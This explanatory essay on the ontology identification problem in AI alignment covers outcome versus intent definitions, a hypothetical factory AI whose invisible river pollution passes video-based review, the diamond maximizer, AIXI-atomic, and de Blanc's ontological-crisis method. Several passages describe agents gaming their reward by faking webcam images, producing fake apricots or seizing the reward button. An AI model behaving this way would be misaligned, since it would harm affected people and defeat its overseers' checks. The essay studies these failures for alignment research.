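# The ontology identification problem: translating between an AI's concepts and human values

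## What it means to define alignment by outcomes

The ontology identification problem is the problem of finding which of the concepts an artificial intelligence (AI) system uses to model the world correspond to what people care about. A system that learns to predict a power grid or a chemical plant develops its own way of dividing the world into parts, and those parts may not match the ones people have words for. The problem is part of AI alignment, the research field that aims to make AI systems act as people want. The essay *A case for AI alignment being difficult* lists it among the problems that make alignment hard, and adds that to some extent it also makes a capable AI harder to build.

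How much the ontology identification problem matters depends on what "aligned" means, and researchers use the word in incompatible ways. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) observe in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* that alignment is a relation, so anyone who uses the word has to say what they want to align and to what. The disagreement that matters most for ontology identification is whether the word describes a system's aims or its effects.

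### Aims and effects

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) defined alignment by an AI's aims. He calls an AI, A, aligned with its human operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." On the podcast AXRP (2021), he called this property "intent alignment", which is its usual name.

An intent-aligned AI can still make many mistakes. Suppose A believes that H likes apples and goes out to buy some, but H actually prefers oranges. Christiano counts A as aligned because A was trying to get H what H wants. He says the same of an assistant who overlooks a harmful side effect, or who notices it but doesn't realise that H would mind. More knowledge would make the assistant better at helping H but, in his usage, not more aligned.

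Two years later, Evan Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, called an agent "impact aligned" if, whatever its motives, it "doesn't take actions that we would judge to be bad/problematic/dangerous/catastrophic." This defines alignment by actions, but when opening a sluice gate is bad, it is mostly because of what happens to the people below. Yudkowsky (2015) had already mentioned outcomes directly in the Arbital page *AI alignment*, where he described the field as the search for ways to build advanced machine intelligences "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". He marked "good" as a placeholder for ideas still under debate.

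An AI can have either property without the other. An AI that ruins a harvest because it was wrong about the soil can be intent aligned, but it is not impact aligned. An AI with hostile goals is impact aligned for as long as it has no opportunity to act on them, even though it is not intent aligned.

One reason to define alignment by outcomes is that outcomes are what people ultimately care about. If an AI poisons a town's water, its good intentions do not undo the harm. Another reason is practical, since little is known about the aims of AI systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that scientists largely lack an understanding of what coherent goals or values, if any, today's frontier systems have, and that alignment research therefore deals in practice with behaviour alone. Christiano concedes much of this. He calls his own definition extremely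 imprecise and says it is unclear how words like "intention" and "motive" apply to an AI. He thinks it is a mistake to equate a system's motive with the objective for which its training optimized it, since evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness and humans do not generally try to maximise it.

Defining alignment by an agent's aims does not remove judgments about outcomes either, at least in Hubinger's scheme. He uses the term "intent aligned" differently from Christiano. An agent's behavioural objective, in Hubinger's terms, is the goal that an ideal observer would infer from everything it does. The agent is intent aligned if a hypothetical agent that pursued this objective without ever making a mistake would be impact aligned. His definition of intent alignment therefore depends on impact alignment. He adds that an intent-aligned agent will be impact aligned if it also stays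 competent at its own goal in unfamiliar conditions.

Readers of Hubinger's post questioned both steps. One commenter pictured a robot whose only goal is to beat its owner at chess. A weak robot plays good moves and harms nobody, while a stronger one might work out how to drug the owner's tea, so whether the same objective counts as aligned depends on how powerful the robot is. After this exchange, Hubinger reworded the definition to refer to optimal behaviour. Another reader raised the case of a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous AI, and could not say in what sense such a researcher lacks competence. Good intent probably implies good impact only when the agent has something close to knowledge of all the consequences that matter, which is more than people normally mean by competence.

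### Objections to judging by results

Christiano called the broader kind of definition defensible, but he did not like it because it includes many subproblems that he regards as less urgent and that probably need quite different techniques. If alignment means that running the AI turns out well, for example, then high-energy physics research that could keep an AI from causing a particle accelerator accident counts as alignment research.

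Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, raises a different objection, which is that defining alignment by outcomes means judging systems in hindsight. He imagines that an AI in the year 2000 had invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The invention would have looked fine by the intentions and knowledge of the time. If Transformers severely harm society decades later, a definition that considers only eventual consequences would retroactively classify the inventor as misaligned. It is also unclear how long to wait before judging. An aligned system can cause harm by accident, and a misaligned one can fail to cause any, so Großmann concludes that nobody can infer misalignment from outcomes alone. He recommends following negligence law, which judges an action by what a person could have known when they took it.

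This is a good objection to a definition under which alignment depends on what finally happens. It is weaker against Hubinger's definition, because "would judge" can refer to an action's expected outcome, as described to a particular judge before anyone takes the action. But then someone has to choose the judge and the description in advance, including the ontology the description uses.

### The terms of a description

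In AI, an ontology is the set of things and properties that a person or system uses to model the world. A gardener can look at a flower bed and see weeds, while a botanist looking at the same bed sees families and species. "Weed" is not one of the botanist's categories, because a weed is just a plant that somebody does not want.

Many of the things in an ontology are latent variables, which are quantities in a model that nobody observes directly but that help to explain what people do observe. For example, a teacher explains a pupil's marks on ten tests by how well the pupil understands arithmetic. She infers this understanding from the marks, since she can't see it, and uses it to predict the mark on the eleventh test.

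A neural network carries information about such a quantity in an internal representation, which is a pattern inside the network, such as the activity of some of its units. For example, the photo application on a phone turns each face into a list of numbers and groups pictures whose lists are similar. It can collect every photograph of someone's aunt without containing the word "aunt" or her name.

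Value concepts are the concepts people use to state what they care about, such as health, consent or happiness. They also tend to be latent. A signature on a form is evidence of consent, but someone who signs under threat has not consented, and no list of observable signs settles every case.

An outcome definition of alignment needs a translation from the AI's concepts to human ones. Suppose an AI forecasts the result of a plan. The forecast is a state of its internal representations, a long list of numbers *z*. People judge descriptions in human terms, such as "the children are healthy". Call such a description *h*, and let *V* be the function that takes a description and gives the judge's verdict. *V* can't be applied to *z* directly, so we need a function *f* that translates the variables of the AI's model into the variables of the human's. The verdict on the plan is then *V*(*f*(*z*)).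 A bad plan can win approval because the forecast *z* is wrong, because *f* mistranslates it, or because the judge's values *V* are poor, and better forecasting would fix only the first of these problems.

In some settings the translation is so easy that it goes unnoticed. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) formally defines alignment by outcomes. It calls a system "externally aligned" if training produces a model which, together with a rule for turning the model's output into decisions, maximises the human's expected utility. The main example is a classifier that decides whether a patient has pneumonia. The model assigns probabilities to the possible diagnoses, the rule picks one, and the human's utility depends on the chosen diagnosis and whether the patient actually has pneumonia. The definition is easy to apply here because the possible answers, "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", are already human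 concepts. A system that plans for a hospital, a factory or a country has no such short list of answers.

People can sometimes judge an outcome by looking at it, without translating the AI's concepts. If a robot has to stack boxes, looking at the boxes is enough. But people can only look after the fact, which is too late to prevent irreversible harm, and they can only check what their senses and available instruments detect.

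*Alignment is proven tractable* (2026), a forum post, raises a newer objection. It argues that much of the older worry about AI assumed that nobody could convey their meaning or values to a computer, and that large language models have made this assumption false. The objection has some merit, since getting a machine to handle the word "toxic" as people do was once a serious obstacle, and the post distinguishes a tractable problem from a solved one. But a model could use the word competently in conversation without being able to use it to report what its own internal representations contain about a particular river.

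Translating concepts between people often takes almost no effort. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that a one-line dictionary entry can be enough to share a concept, because the listener lives in the same world and can work out the rest. An AI that learned from other data, or that predicts things no human tracks, may not arrive at the same concept from the same definition. The paper also points out that human concepts themselves split, merge and change names over the history of inquiry.

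### A river that looks clean

Suppose an AI runs a factory that makes waterproof coatings. It chooses the production process and decides what to do with the waste water, which flows into a river. Downstream, the water is clear, with no foam or dead fish, but it contains a harmful chemical, a by-product of a new process that the AI chose because it was cheaper. The AI's predictor, the part that models the world and forecasts observations, gets all of this right. One pattern in its activations rises and falls with the concentration of the chemical, and others track what happens to people who drink the water, but none of these patterns is labeled.

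Suppose first that the judge sees only video of the river. She reasonably approves, because everything she can see supports approval. Under an outcome definition that relies on her judgment, the factory counts as aligned. The problem is worse if the company uses her approval to choose between plans, because a plan that poisons the river invisibly scores as high as one that keeps it clean. If the poisonous plan also saves money, the company will choose it. More cameras would catch more kinds of harm, but not those that don't show up on video.

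The judge could instead read a report, written in familiar words, that the waste water contains a solvent, that the villages downstream drink from the river, and that people who drink the water for ten years will get liver disease more often. She would disapprove at once, without needing to know any chemistry. All the difficulty is now in producing the report. Somebody has to find the right patterns among the activations and connect them to "solvent", "drink" and "liver disease". If they mistakenly pick a pattern that tracks how the river looks on video, the report will only describe what the video shows.

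A true report can mislead too. Suppose the concentration is below the legal limit because the law has not caught up with the new process. A judge who reads only that it is below the limit may well approve. So besides being true, the report has to include the facts that would change her mind, and those depend on what she values. Whoever writes the translation therefore needs some idea of *V* to know which parts of *z* are worth translating.

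The hardest case is an effect for which people have no word. Suppose the chemical instead makes nobody ill but, over a generation, alters how the people of the valley live with each other. The predictor tracks this change with a single latent variable that overlaps with what people call mood, memory and attachment but matches none of them. The report could list every measurement that will change, but a thousand correct numbers would leave the judge with no idea whether to mind. It could use the nearest familiar word and describe people as "somewhat calmer", but she might then approve of calm, which is not what happens. Or someone could teach her the new concept with examples over several weeks. She might then be able to judge the change, but whoever chose the examples may have shaped her verdict, and if the AI chose them, it helped determine its own assessment.

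The judge who saw only the video lacked facts, whereas this judge lacks a concept. The first judge would have disapproved if she had known about the solvent, so in a reasonable sense her informed verdict already existed. With the nameless effect, it is doubtful that "what she would judge" refers to anything definite before the judge has the concept, and different ways of teaching it could lead her to different answers.

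*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that any fixed encoding of values will fit badly with situations that the AI's own operation brings about. In one of its examples, millions of people use AI to write, and the difference between human and machine authorship becomes an ethical question that did not exist when the values were encoded. The example supports the claim that new distinctions appear. It is weaker evidence that people have no way to judge them, since most people formed some view about machine-written letters by drawing on older ideas such as honesty and effort. People can sometimes judge a thing they have no word for by extending an old concept, though nobody can say in advance which concepts will extend.

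### Three questions for any outcome definition

The judges in the river example would give different verdicts on the same factory, and "aligned if we would not judge its actions bad" does not specify whose verdict to accept. Before we can apply such a definition, we have to settle who judges, what description of the outcome they judge, and how to obtain that description from the system's representations.

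Hubinger's definition specifies the judge only as "we" and leaves the other questions open. This is a minor fault in a post meant to sort out terminology. A reviewer who wanted more mathematics nearly everywhere else in the post found this definition more or less clear and saw no need to formalise it, because it states the problem the field is trying to solve. The definition may be clear enough as a statement of the goal, but it isn't clear enough to use as a test on the factory, because the test gives one answer with the video and another with the report. *Misaligned by Design* is more specific. Its judge is a human with a utility function, its description is a diagnosis, and the labels serve as the translation.

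In *What is the alignment problem*, Wentworth (2025) asks whether the results an agent tends to produce look optimized for what a human values. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, Carlsmith defines success as avoiding a bad AI takeover while still getting the benefits of the technology. Both approaches require a description of the outcome and a judge to evaluate it.

### Two neighbouring problems

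The translation problem is separate from the question of whether a system has the goal its makers intended, though people often confuse the two. Even if the report on the river is perfect and people can see that the plan is bad, the AI may still discharge the chemical, because its goal is cheap coatings and nothing in that goal refers to livers. Conversely, an AI might have exactly the goal its makers intended, but they might be unable to confirm this because they can't read its forecasts.

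The two problems are related, because giving a system a goal in human terms requires connecting a human concept with something in the system, which is a translation in the opposite direction. *How to specify an alignment target*, a blog post on how developers choose what to aim for, breaks this into steps: begin with a broad idea such as helpfulness, write it out as a detailed specification, and then turn the specification into data or rules that training can use. The post describes the hoped-for result as a faithful translation inside the AI. A developer who could read the system's concepts reliably could check whether that translation had worked, but would still need a training method that makes the system act on it.

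The other related problem is how to combine the values of different people. The factory owner and a family downstream may accept every word of the same accurate report and still disagree about whether the jobs are worth the illness, and no improvement in the report will settle that disagreement. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) offers a scheme that helps to separate these problems. He borrows it from the economics of delegation, where a "principal" hands a task to an "agent", and lets misalignment vary along three axes: objectives (how well the system's objective captures the true goal), information (how much the people involved can observe and verify), and principals (whose interests count). Progress on one axis does not guarantee progress on another. A system with a perfect objective can still go wrong because nobody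 can check its outputs, and a transparent, high-performing system can serve one group at the expense of another. Translation belongs mostly to the information axis, the intended goal to the objectives axis, and the disagreement between the owner and the family to the principals axis.

Großmann similarly separates the normative problem of deciding what the target should be from the epistemic problem of finding out what people want and what actions will cause. Wentworth deliberately sets aside how to combine different people's values and considers a single human. This is a sensible way to study translation, since the problem is already hard with one person.

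LaCroix warns, though, that his axes interact in practice, and the river example shows one way this happens. A family that has fished the same stretch of water for generations may have words for states of the river that the factory's engineers have never needed. A report that leaves those states out may count as complete if the engineer judges it, but if the family does, it is incomplete and somebody has to search the activations again.

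## The diamond maximizer: a goal stated in terms of atoms

Health and consent are vague, which may be why they are hard to find inside an AI's model. One way to test this is to pick a goal that isn't vague. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asked how to specify a program that, given vast computing power, makes as much diamond as is physically possible. He chose diamond because chemists can define it exactly, not because anyone wants such a machine.

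In his definition, a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, however many neutrons it has. It counts for as long as it is joined by covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, to exactly four other carbon atoms. The utility of a history of the universe, the number that ranks it against other histories, is the time each carbon atom spends bonded this way, added up over all carbon atoms. The page first gave the number of neighbours as three, until a reader, Malcolm Ocean, asked whether it should be four. Carbon atoms with three carbon neighbours form graphite, so a machine following the first wording could have filled the universe with graphite instead of diamond.

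An exact goal means the designer doesn't have to convey complicated human values, and unlimited computing power means the program doesn't have to plan efficiently. Some difficulties remain. A computer that is part of the physical world can damage itself or build helpers that don't share its goal, and other agents may predict its choices and exploit them. Yudkowsky therefore also described an easier "unreflective" version, in which the program runs on a sealed computer and meets no other agents like itself. He thought ontology identification was plausibly the main difficulty left in this version. Christiano doubted that the diamond problem was much easier than the one people really care about.

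Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* divides the remaining difficulty into two problems. First, the programmers may not know what diamond is ultimately made of, since protons consist of quarks and quarks may consist of something else. Second, even if they know exactly what diamond is, they may not know where to find it in the machine's model. An exact definition of diamond supplies the function *V*, which scores a description, but not the function *f*, which produces the description from the machine's internal state.

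### Finding diamond inside a predictor

The page starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards in response to its actions. It gives more weight to programs that are simple and have predicted well, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. A finite variant, AIXI-tl, considers only programs shorter than *l* bits that run in less than time *t*. To make such an agent maximize diamond, a designer would have to replace the reward with the amount of diamond.

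She can't, because the programs are black boxes. She knows what a program's output means, since it has to match the webcam's bit stream, but she has no general rule for interpreting the rest of the program. One program may contain a model of the world that is accurate to the atom, in a format she has never seen. Arbital describes an extreme case, a program that predicts well by simulating a universe where a superintelligent civilization evolves and has some motive to predict the webcam. To count diamonds there, a utility function would have to find the civilization and decode its thoughts, and even that would work only if somebody in it had already estimated how much diamond our world contains.

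Since the output is the one part she understands, she might settle for rewarding pictures of diamonds. The machine could then take control of the webcam and show it pictures. (The guarded diamond in the SmartVault problem, from the Alignment Research Center, turns on the same gap.)

She could instead allow only models whose format she knows in advance. Suppose she works in 1900 and believes atoms are the smallest things. She builds AIXI-atomic, which considers only universes made of classical atoms. In every model, the number 6 stands for a carbon atom and is followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function counts the 6s whose lists contain exactly four 6s. In the page's simplified example, she also has a rule for converting each simulated universe into webcam images, and classical laws patched to fit every observation so far.

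Then experiments reveal nuclei and quantum effects. A person who wanted diamonds would conclude that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along. AIXI-atomic cannot conclude this, because none of its models contains a nucleus. Its simplest remaining explanation is that a gigantic computer, built of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the webcam. AIXI-atomic would then count the diamonds in the universe around that computer. It isn't obvious how it would try to make more of them, but there is no reason to expect it to make diamonds in our world.

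Adding quantum models doesn't help if the utility function stays the same. The machine picks the action *a* that maximises Σ *P*(*h*)*U*(*h*,*a*), a sum over hypotheses *h* about the world. Suppose it gives quantum universes a total probability of 0.999999, but their models contain no 6s for *U* to count, so *U* is zero whatever the machine does. The choice then depends entirely on the remaining one-in-a-million chance that the world is classical, just as it would if the machine had ruled quantum universes out.

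Building quantum fields into the format instead of atoms wouldn't remove the problem, because physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and the design would fail in the same way if something else turned out to underlie them. A realistic machine would also run into the problem long before physics changed. It couldn't model an aeroplane atom by atom, so it would use a model of wings for aerodynamics and a model of atoms for chemistry, and it would revise these models whenever it found more efficient ones. The first revision could leave a goal stated in terms of the old model with nothing to refer to.

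A map of the world on several levels might solve this by keeping the goal attached to "diamond" on an upper level while the lower levels change. According to Arbital, nobody had yet proposed how to do probability theory with such maps, even given infinite computing power. (Later work on natural latents looks for conditions under which a concept in one model must have a counterpart in another.)

The machine could also ask its programmers whenever it is unsure what its goal refers to. But it would first have to find them in its model, and if it defines them as made of carbon atoms, it can no longer find them under the new physics, just as it can no longer find diamonds. Christiano objected in the comments that if the machine had learned what a programmer is from what it perceives, the same learning would continue under the new physics, and its idea of what "programmer" refers to would probably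 adjust by itself. Six months later he still considered this objection serious, and reported that Nick Bostrom had independently raised it too. He thought the problem came from the choice of example, because diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition in by hand.

Christiano is right that hand-written definitions are a poor model of how AI systems now get their concepts, since neural networks learn theirs. But the problem remains, because the designer still has to connect the goal to whatever the machine has learned.

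The page suggests making that connection by keeping the models readable. One way is to express every hypothesis as a dynamic Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which ones influence which over time. Such networks can represent any computation with bounded memory, and they let a designer refer to "the cause of this picture", which has no meaning for an arbitrary program. The hope is that the simplest accurate model in a language like this will already include diamond as a category. But the simplest network might simulate some other program, and the diamonds would then be as hard to find as before.

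In a readable model, the designer could search for diamond by its structure. She would look for things made of six X, six Y and six Z that are bound to four similar things in a tetrahedral pattern, and repeat the search whenever the model changed. She would have to guess how the model will represent carbon, and her guess may settle questions she hasn't thought about. The pattern fits carbon-12, which has six protons, six neutrons and six electrons. The search would miss carbon-14 because it has eight neutrons, even though it forms the same kind of bonds and Yudkowsky's definition includes it.

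Arbital compares carbon-14 to chimpanzees. People who are used to valuing whole human minds learn that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have many of the same parts, but with a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language. A biologist could know every fact about a chimpanzee's brain and still wonder whether to care about the chimpanzee as a person. A rule that redefines "person" in terms of brain parts will include or exclude chimpanzees, even if whoever wrote it never thought about them.

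### Learning the goal from examples

Another suggestion on the page is to identify diamonds as the causes of pictures of diamonds. Like Christiano's alternative, it starts from what the machine perceives. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, describes a teacher who shows an AI objects through a webcam and says which are strawberries. The teacher means that the thing causing these pixels is a strawberry, but the AI receives only the pixels and could learn that a strawberry is a certain arrangement of them. Both concepts fit all the examples, and an AI that learned the pixel concept could reach its goal by holding a photograph up to the camera.

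Telling the AI to look for causes helps only partly, because a picture has many causes, including the light, the fruit and the plant it grew on. The label has causes too. In Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, a person puts a glove in front of the webcam and presses a button to mark it as a positive example. "Whatever makes the person press the button" fits the data as well as "glove" does, and fits better if the person sometimes presses it by mistake.

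Arbital's *Environmental goals* states this as a small formal problem. Let *E*₁ be 1 when there is an apricot on a plate and 0 when there isn't, and let *E*₂ to *E*ₙ describe the rest of the environment. During training, the designers restrict the agent's actions so that only the first *m* variables can change and the others stay at zero. Under this restriction the reward *R* always equals *E*₁, so "maximise *R*" and "maximise *E*₁" fit the training data equally well. Once the designers lift the restriction, the agent can change the other variables too, and some of their non-zero values produce reward more easily and without an apricot. These values might represent a convincing fake apricot or control of the reward button. One would expect the agent to make apricots at first and switch to the easier method when it becomes available, though nobody had run the experiment when the page appeared.

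One proposed remedy is to widen the agent's range of action in stages. In the early stages, a second signal, *Q*, marks when the agent has earned the reward in a fake way. The designers then switch *Q* off and keep widening the range, hoping that the agent has learned to pursue real apricots. Yudkowsky thought researchers were then closer to being able to try this than to identifying causes, but he suspected that it might only train the agent not to interfere with its own reward. He had more hope that an agent aimed at the cause would keep making apricots if somebody else tampered with the button.

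Christiano pointed out a stranger problem with goals about causes. An AI advanced enough to model distant superintelligences would have to consider that they might be simulating AIs just like it. By deciding to run enough of these simulations, they could make almost anything the most probable cause of what the AI sees.

### De Blanc's translation between models

All these proposals are ways to find the valued thing in the new model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an earlier method, which keeps the utility function in the old model and translates each new state back into it. De Blanc says an agent faces an ontological crisis when it replaces its model and its goal may have no clear meaning in the new one. In his example, an agent has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers specified through the movement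 of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms may not appear at all. He considered defining goals over observations instead, as AIXI does, but found this unsatisfactory because builders care about the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate.

De Blanc represents an ontology as a finite state model in which the world is in one of *n* hidden states. When the agent takes an action *x*, the world moves to a new state, and the matrix *T*ˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states. The agent then receives an observation, and the matrix *A* gives the probability of each observation in each state. The old model *O*₀ and the new model *O*₁ share the same actions and observations but can have different numbers of states. The utility function *U* gives a number to each state of *O*₀.

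The translation φ maps each state of the new model to probabilities over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities, which de Blanc writes as *U* ∘ φ. This has the same form as *V*(*f*(*z*)), because the values stay in their original ontology and φ translates the new description of the world into it.

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models have nearly the same structure, φ should be nearly one-to-one. To find such a map, he adds a second one, ψ, from old states to new ones. (He calls it φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse.) Each model should then be able to simulate the other. Translating a state from the new model into the old one, applying an action there and translating the result back should give nearly the same prediction as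 applying the action in the new model. The same should hold in the other direction. A state and its translation should also predict the same observations.

He measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For true probabilities *p* and approximate probabilities *q*, this is Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ). It is zero when the two agree and infinite if *q* gives no chance to something that *p* allows. For two matrices, *D* adds up the divergences of their columns. The method chooses φ and ψ to minimize

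Σₓ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ ψ*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σₓ *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣψ) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁ψ).

(The printed formula has an extra map in each of the two *A* terms, but the matrix sizes don't allow it, and de Blanc's text describes the version above.)

His example is an agent in a corridor. In the old model the corridor has four squares. The agent can step left or right, stays where it is if it walks into an end, and sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so that square has utility 1 and the others have 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc searched for the maps by hill climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements. The search found several local optima, and the best of ten runs gave this φ:

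| New square | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The same run gave this ψ:

| Old square | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.715 | 0.270 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.283 | 0.715 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

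New square 5 corresponds to old square 4, so it gets utility 1 and every other square gets 0. The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect.

The match is much rougher in the middle of the corridor. Suppose the agent steps left from new square 4 to new square 3. To predict this through the old model, φ translates new square 4 into old square 3, and a step left from there leads to old square 2. ψ then translates old square 2 into new square 2 with probability 0.715, and into new square 3, the right answer, with probability only 0.270. De Blanc remarks that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it, which is true at the ends of the corridor but not for new square 3. That square comes back as itself with probability 0.276 and is more likely to come back as square 2 (0.360) or square 4 (0.355).

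### Where the translation gives a bad answer

The corridor is an easy test because the goal is at an end, and the agent can see when it is at an end. Suppose the old model instead gave utility 1 to square 2, −1 to square 3 and 0 to the ends. New square 3, the middle square, then gets 0.503 − 0.496 = 0.007, which makes it very slightly good. But because the corridor is symmetrical, we can swap left and right in both maps without changing the total mismatch, and the middle square's utility then becomes −0.007. So whether the square counts as good or bad depends on which of two equally well-matched solutions the search happened to find.

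An error of 0.007 would rarely matter, but ties can have serious consequences. Imagine an agent that can be in either of two rooms, north or south, which look the same from inside. It can stay or switch rooms, and its goal is to be in the north room. It then adopts a new model with the same structure. A φ that matches north with north has zero mismatch, and so does one that matches north with south. With the second map, the agent would spend all its time in the wrong room. More computing power wouldn't help, since both maps are perfect by de Blanc's measure. The tie follows from his requirement that the names of states make no difference. In practice, the agent could probably use its records of where it has been to tell which room is which, but the method doesn't use them.

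Averaging also causes problems. It works well when utility rises steadily along the corridor, as when old utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give new square 3 a sensible 1.495. But an average can't fall outside the range of the old utilities, so if the new model includes a harm worse than anything the old model could represent, *U* ∘ φ will understate it. And if φ matched a chimpanzee half with "person" and half with "thing", the chimpanzee would get a value halfway between the two. That might be a reasonable view of chimpanzees, but it would come from the transition probabilities without anyone having considered what we owe chimpanzees.

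De Blanc called his method ad hoc, said it was computationally intractable for large ontologies, and hoped it would prompt others to find better ones. In the forum thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader thought it premature to look for specific algorithms when choosing and upgrading an ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems. Another asked why he had used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which isn't symmetrical. The question is fair, because a different measure of mismatch could favour a different map, and the paper doesn't explain why this one should determine what the agent values. But the choice of measure can't be the main fault, because any measure based only on structure will leave the two rooms tied.

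### Rescuing the utility function

A principle about values might succeed where structure alone fails. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes the norm that when X turns out to be composed of Y, people should by default feel about Y as they felt about X. It makes no claim about how people actually react.

The main example is a species that values warmth for its own sake, whether or not anyone feels it. Its scientists discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Imagining particles in motion gives nobody a warm feeling, so some members of the species despair and say that heat doesn't really exist. According to the principle, they have mixed a value judgment into the physics. The physics shows only that heat is not a basic ingredient of the universe. Nobody has to accept the further claim that only basic heat could have value. AIXI-atomic in effect makes the same mistake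 when it ignores every diamond that isn't made of fundamental carbon.

The page's argument for the principle rests on the intuition that it isn't sensible to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere. Someone who is confused about heat could come to value the motion of particles, or could stop valuing warmth altogether. Consistency alone doesn't determine which to choose, because a person who fully adopted either attitude would have no wish to change. Most people will find the principle an attractive starting point, but someone who has already stopped caring about warmth has no reason to accept it.

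Some rescues are more complicated, according to the page. Suppose the species had valued the "heat" of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing. When it learns that the two are physically different, it might value both or change its mind about one of them.

Or suppose that people had built a moral theory around caroric, the fluid they believed heat to be, and then learned that it doesn't exist. It seems better for them to go back to the feeling about warmth that came before the theory than to look for the nearest thing to such a fluid, perhaps electricity. The page suggests treating someone who held that goodness is whatever God commands, and who then stops believing in God, in the same way. But if a woman believes in private property and is then troubled to learn that property is made of atoms, she may reasonably keep her moral theory as it is, because it didn't rest on a factual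 error.

The page doesn't settle how far back to go. One policy would keep people's explicit moral theories wherever this isn't an enormous stretch, and another would keep only the underlying intuitions. Many moral theories are incoherent or cruel, which favours keeping only the intuitions. But the Christian belief that God created souls equal helped bring about opposition to slavery, and anyone who discarded every theory with a factual error in its history might lose the conviction that all thinking beings have rights. One suggestion is to let a single person review the results of each policy and reject any that horrify them. But the page also notes that the ancient Greeks might have been horrified by how little the future would think of a glorious death in battle.

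### When several rescues fit

The rule "if X is composed of Y, value Y" assumes somebody already knows what X is composed of. Physicists had supplied the answer for heat, and there was only one serious candidate. Under this rule, the species should go on valuing heat, but the rule is much less useful for choosing between candidates. Bayesian Investor's *Ontological Crises* (2018) similarly complains that it is moderately obvious how people would want to resolve the usual examples.

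Jade is a harder example. People had prized it for thousands of years before mineralogists found that the name covered two different minerals, nephrite and jadeite. A collector who learns this could value both minerals, only the one used in the oldest carvings, or anything with the right colour and toughness. Each choice rescues the value the collector placed on jade.

Arbital suggests finding the right rescue by asking what people would have valued if they had grown up knowing the truth. This works for heat, since a child who always knew about particles would presumably still like warm summers. It works less well for jade. A child who grew up knowing about the two kinds might value either or both, depending on who taught her, so we would learn more from her answer about her upbringing than about what the collector valued.

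A better test is why the person valued the thing. Somebody who wants a diamond for a ring has reason to refuse carbon-14, which is radioactive and slowly decays into nitrogen, while a chemist interested only in the bonds does not. In the two-room example, if the designers wanted the agent in the north room because the charger is there, they only have to find the charger in the new model. Asking why settles many cases that comparing structure can't. It doesn't help with the diamond maximizer, which by stipulation has no further reason for wanting diamond.

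The test has limits even for people, because their reasons can disappear too. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, imagines a devout Christian who helps the poor because the Bible tells her to. She loses her faith but decides that she still wants to help the poor, now out of common decency. Another person could just as sincerely have followed the original reason and stopped helping. Pärnpuu argues that ontology identification is a collection of problems that vary in difficulty and call for different methods. That seems right. In some cases the old concept corresponds to one thing in the new model, and the task is to find it. In others the old concept never distinguished between the candidates, so there may be no fact about which one the person meant.

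This matters for any plan to learn a translation from data. The forum discussion *implications of automated ontology identification* asks where the information about our values would come from if a machine could learn the right translation from a limited set of human answers to objective questions. In the two-room case, the answers might be enough, because one reply to "is this the north room?" settles which room is which. But the designer of 1900 had no view on whether an atom with two extra neutrons counts as carbon, so no number of her answers about ordinary diamonds would reveal one. She would have to learn about neutrons and then decide.

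## Wentworth's definition: results that look optimized for human values

The designer of 1900 had no view on the heavier carbon atoms because she had unknowingly assumed that all carbon atoms were alike. John Wentworth's 2025 essay on defining the alignment problem starts by considering assumptions of this kind. He argues that most goals make sense only if certain patterns hold in the world, and that most of the work of stating a problem precisely is describing those patterns. He then asks which patterns must hold for "this AI is aligned with human values" to mean anything.

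His first example is a farmer who wants his newest hen to be third in the pecking order. If hen A pecks hen B, and B pecks hen C, then A usually pecks C too, so the farmer can rank the whole flock from top to bottom. This pattern is an observed fact about hens. If the flock were instead full of hens pecking each other in circles, there would be no third place for the new hen to take.

Another example is a worker who sorts blue eggs from red cubes. The eggs also tend to be furry and the cubes smooth, so the objects form two clusters even if an occasional egg is purple. If the objects varied continuously instead, she could still divide them at some shade of purple, but she could infer little about their other properties from that division.

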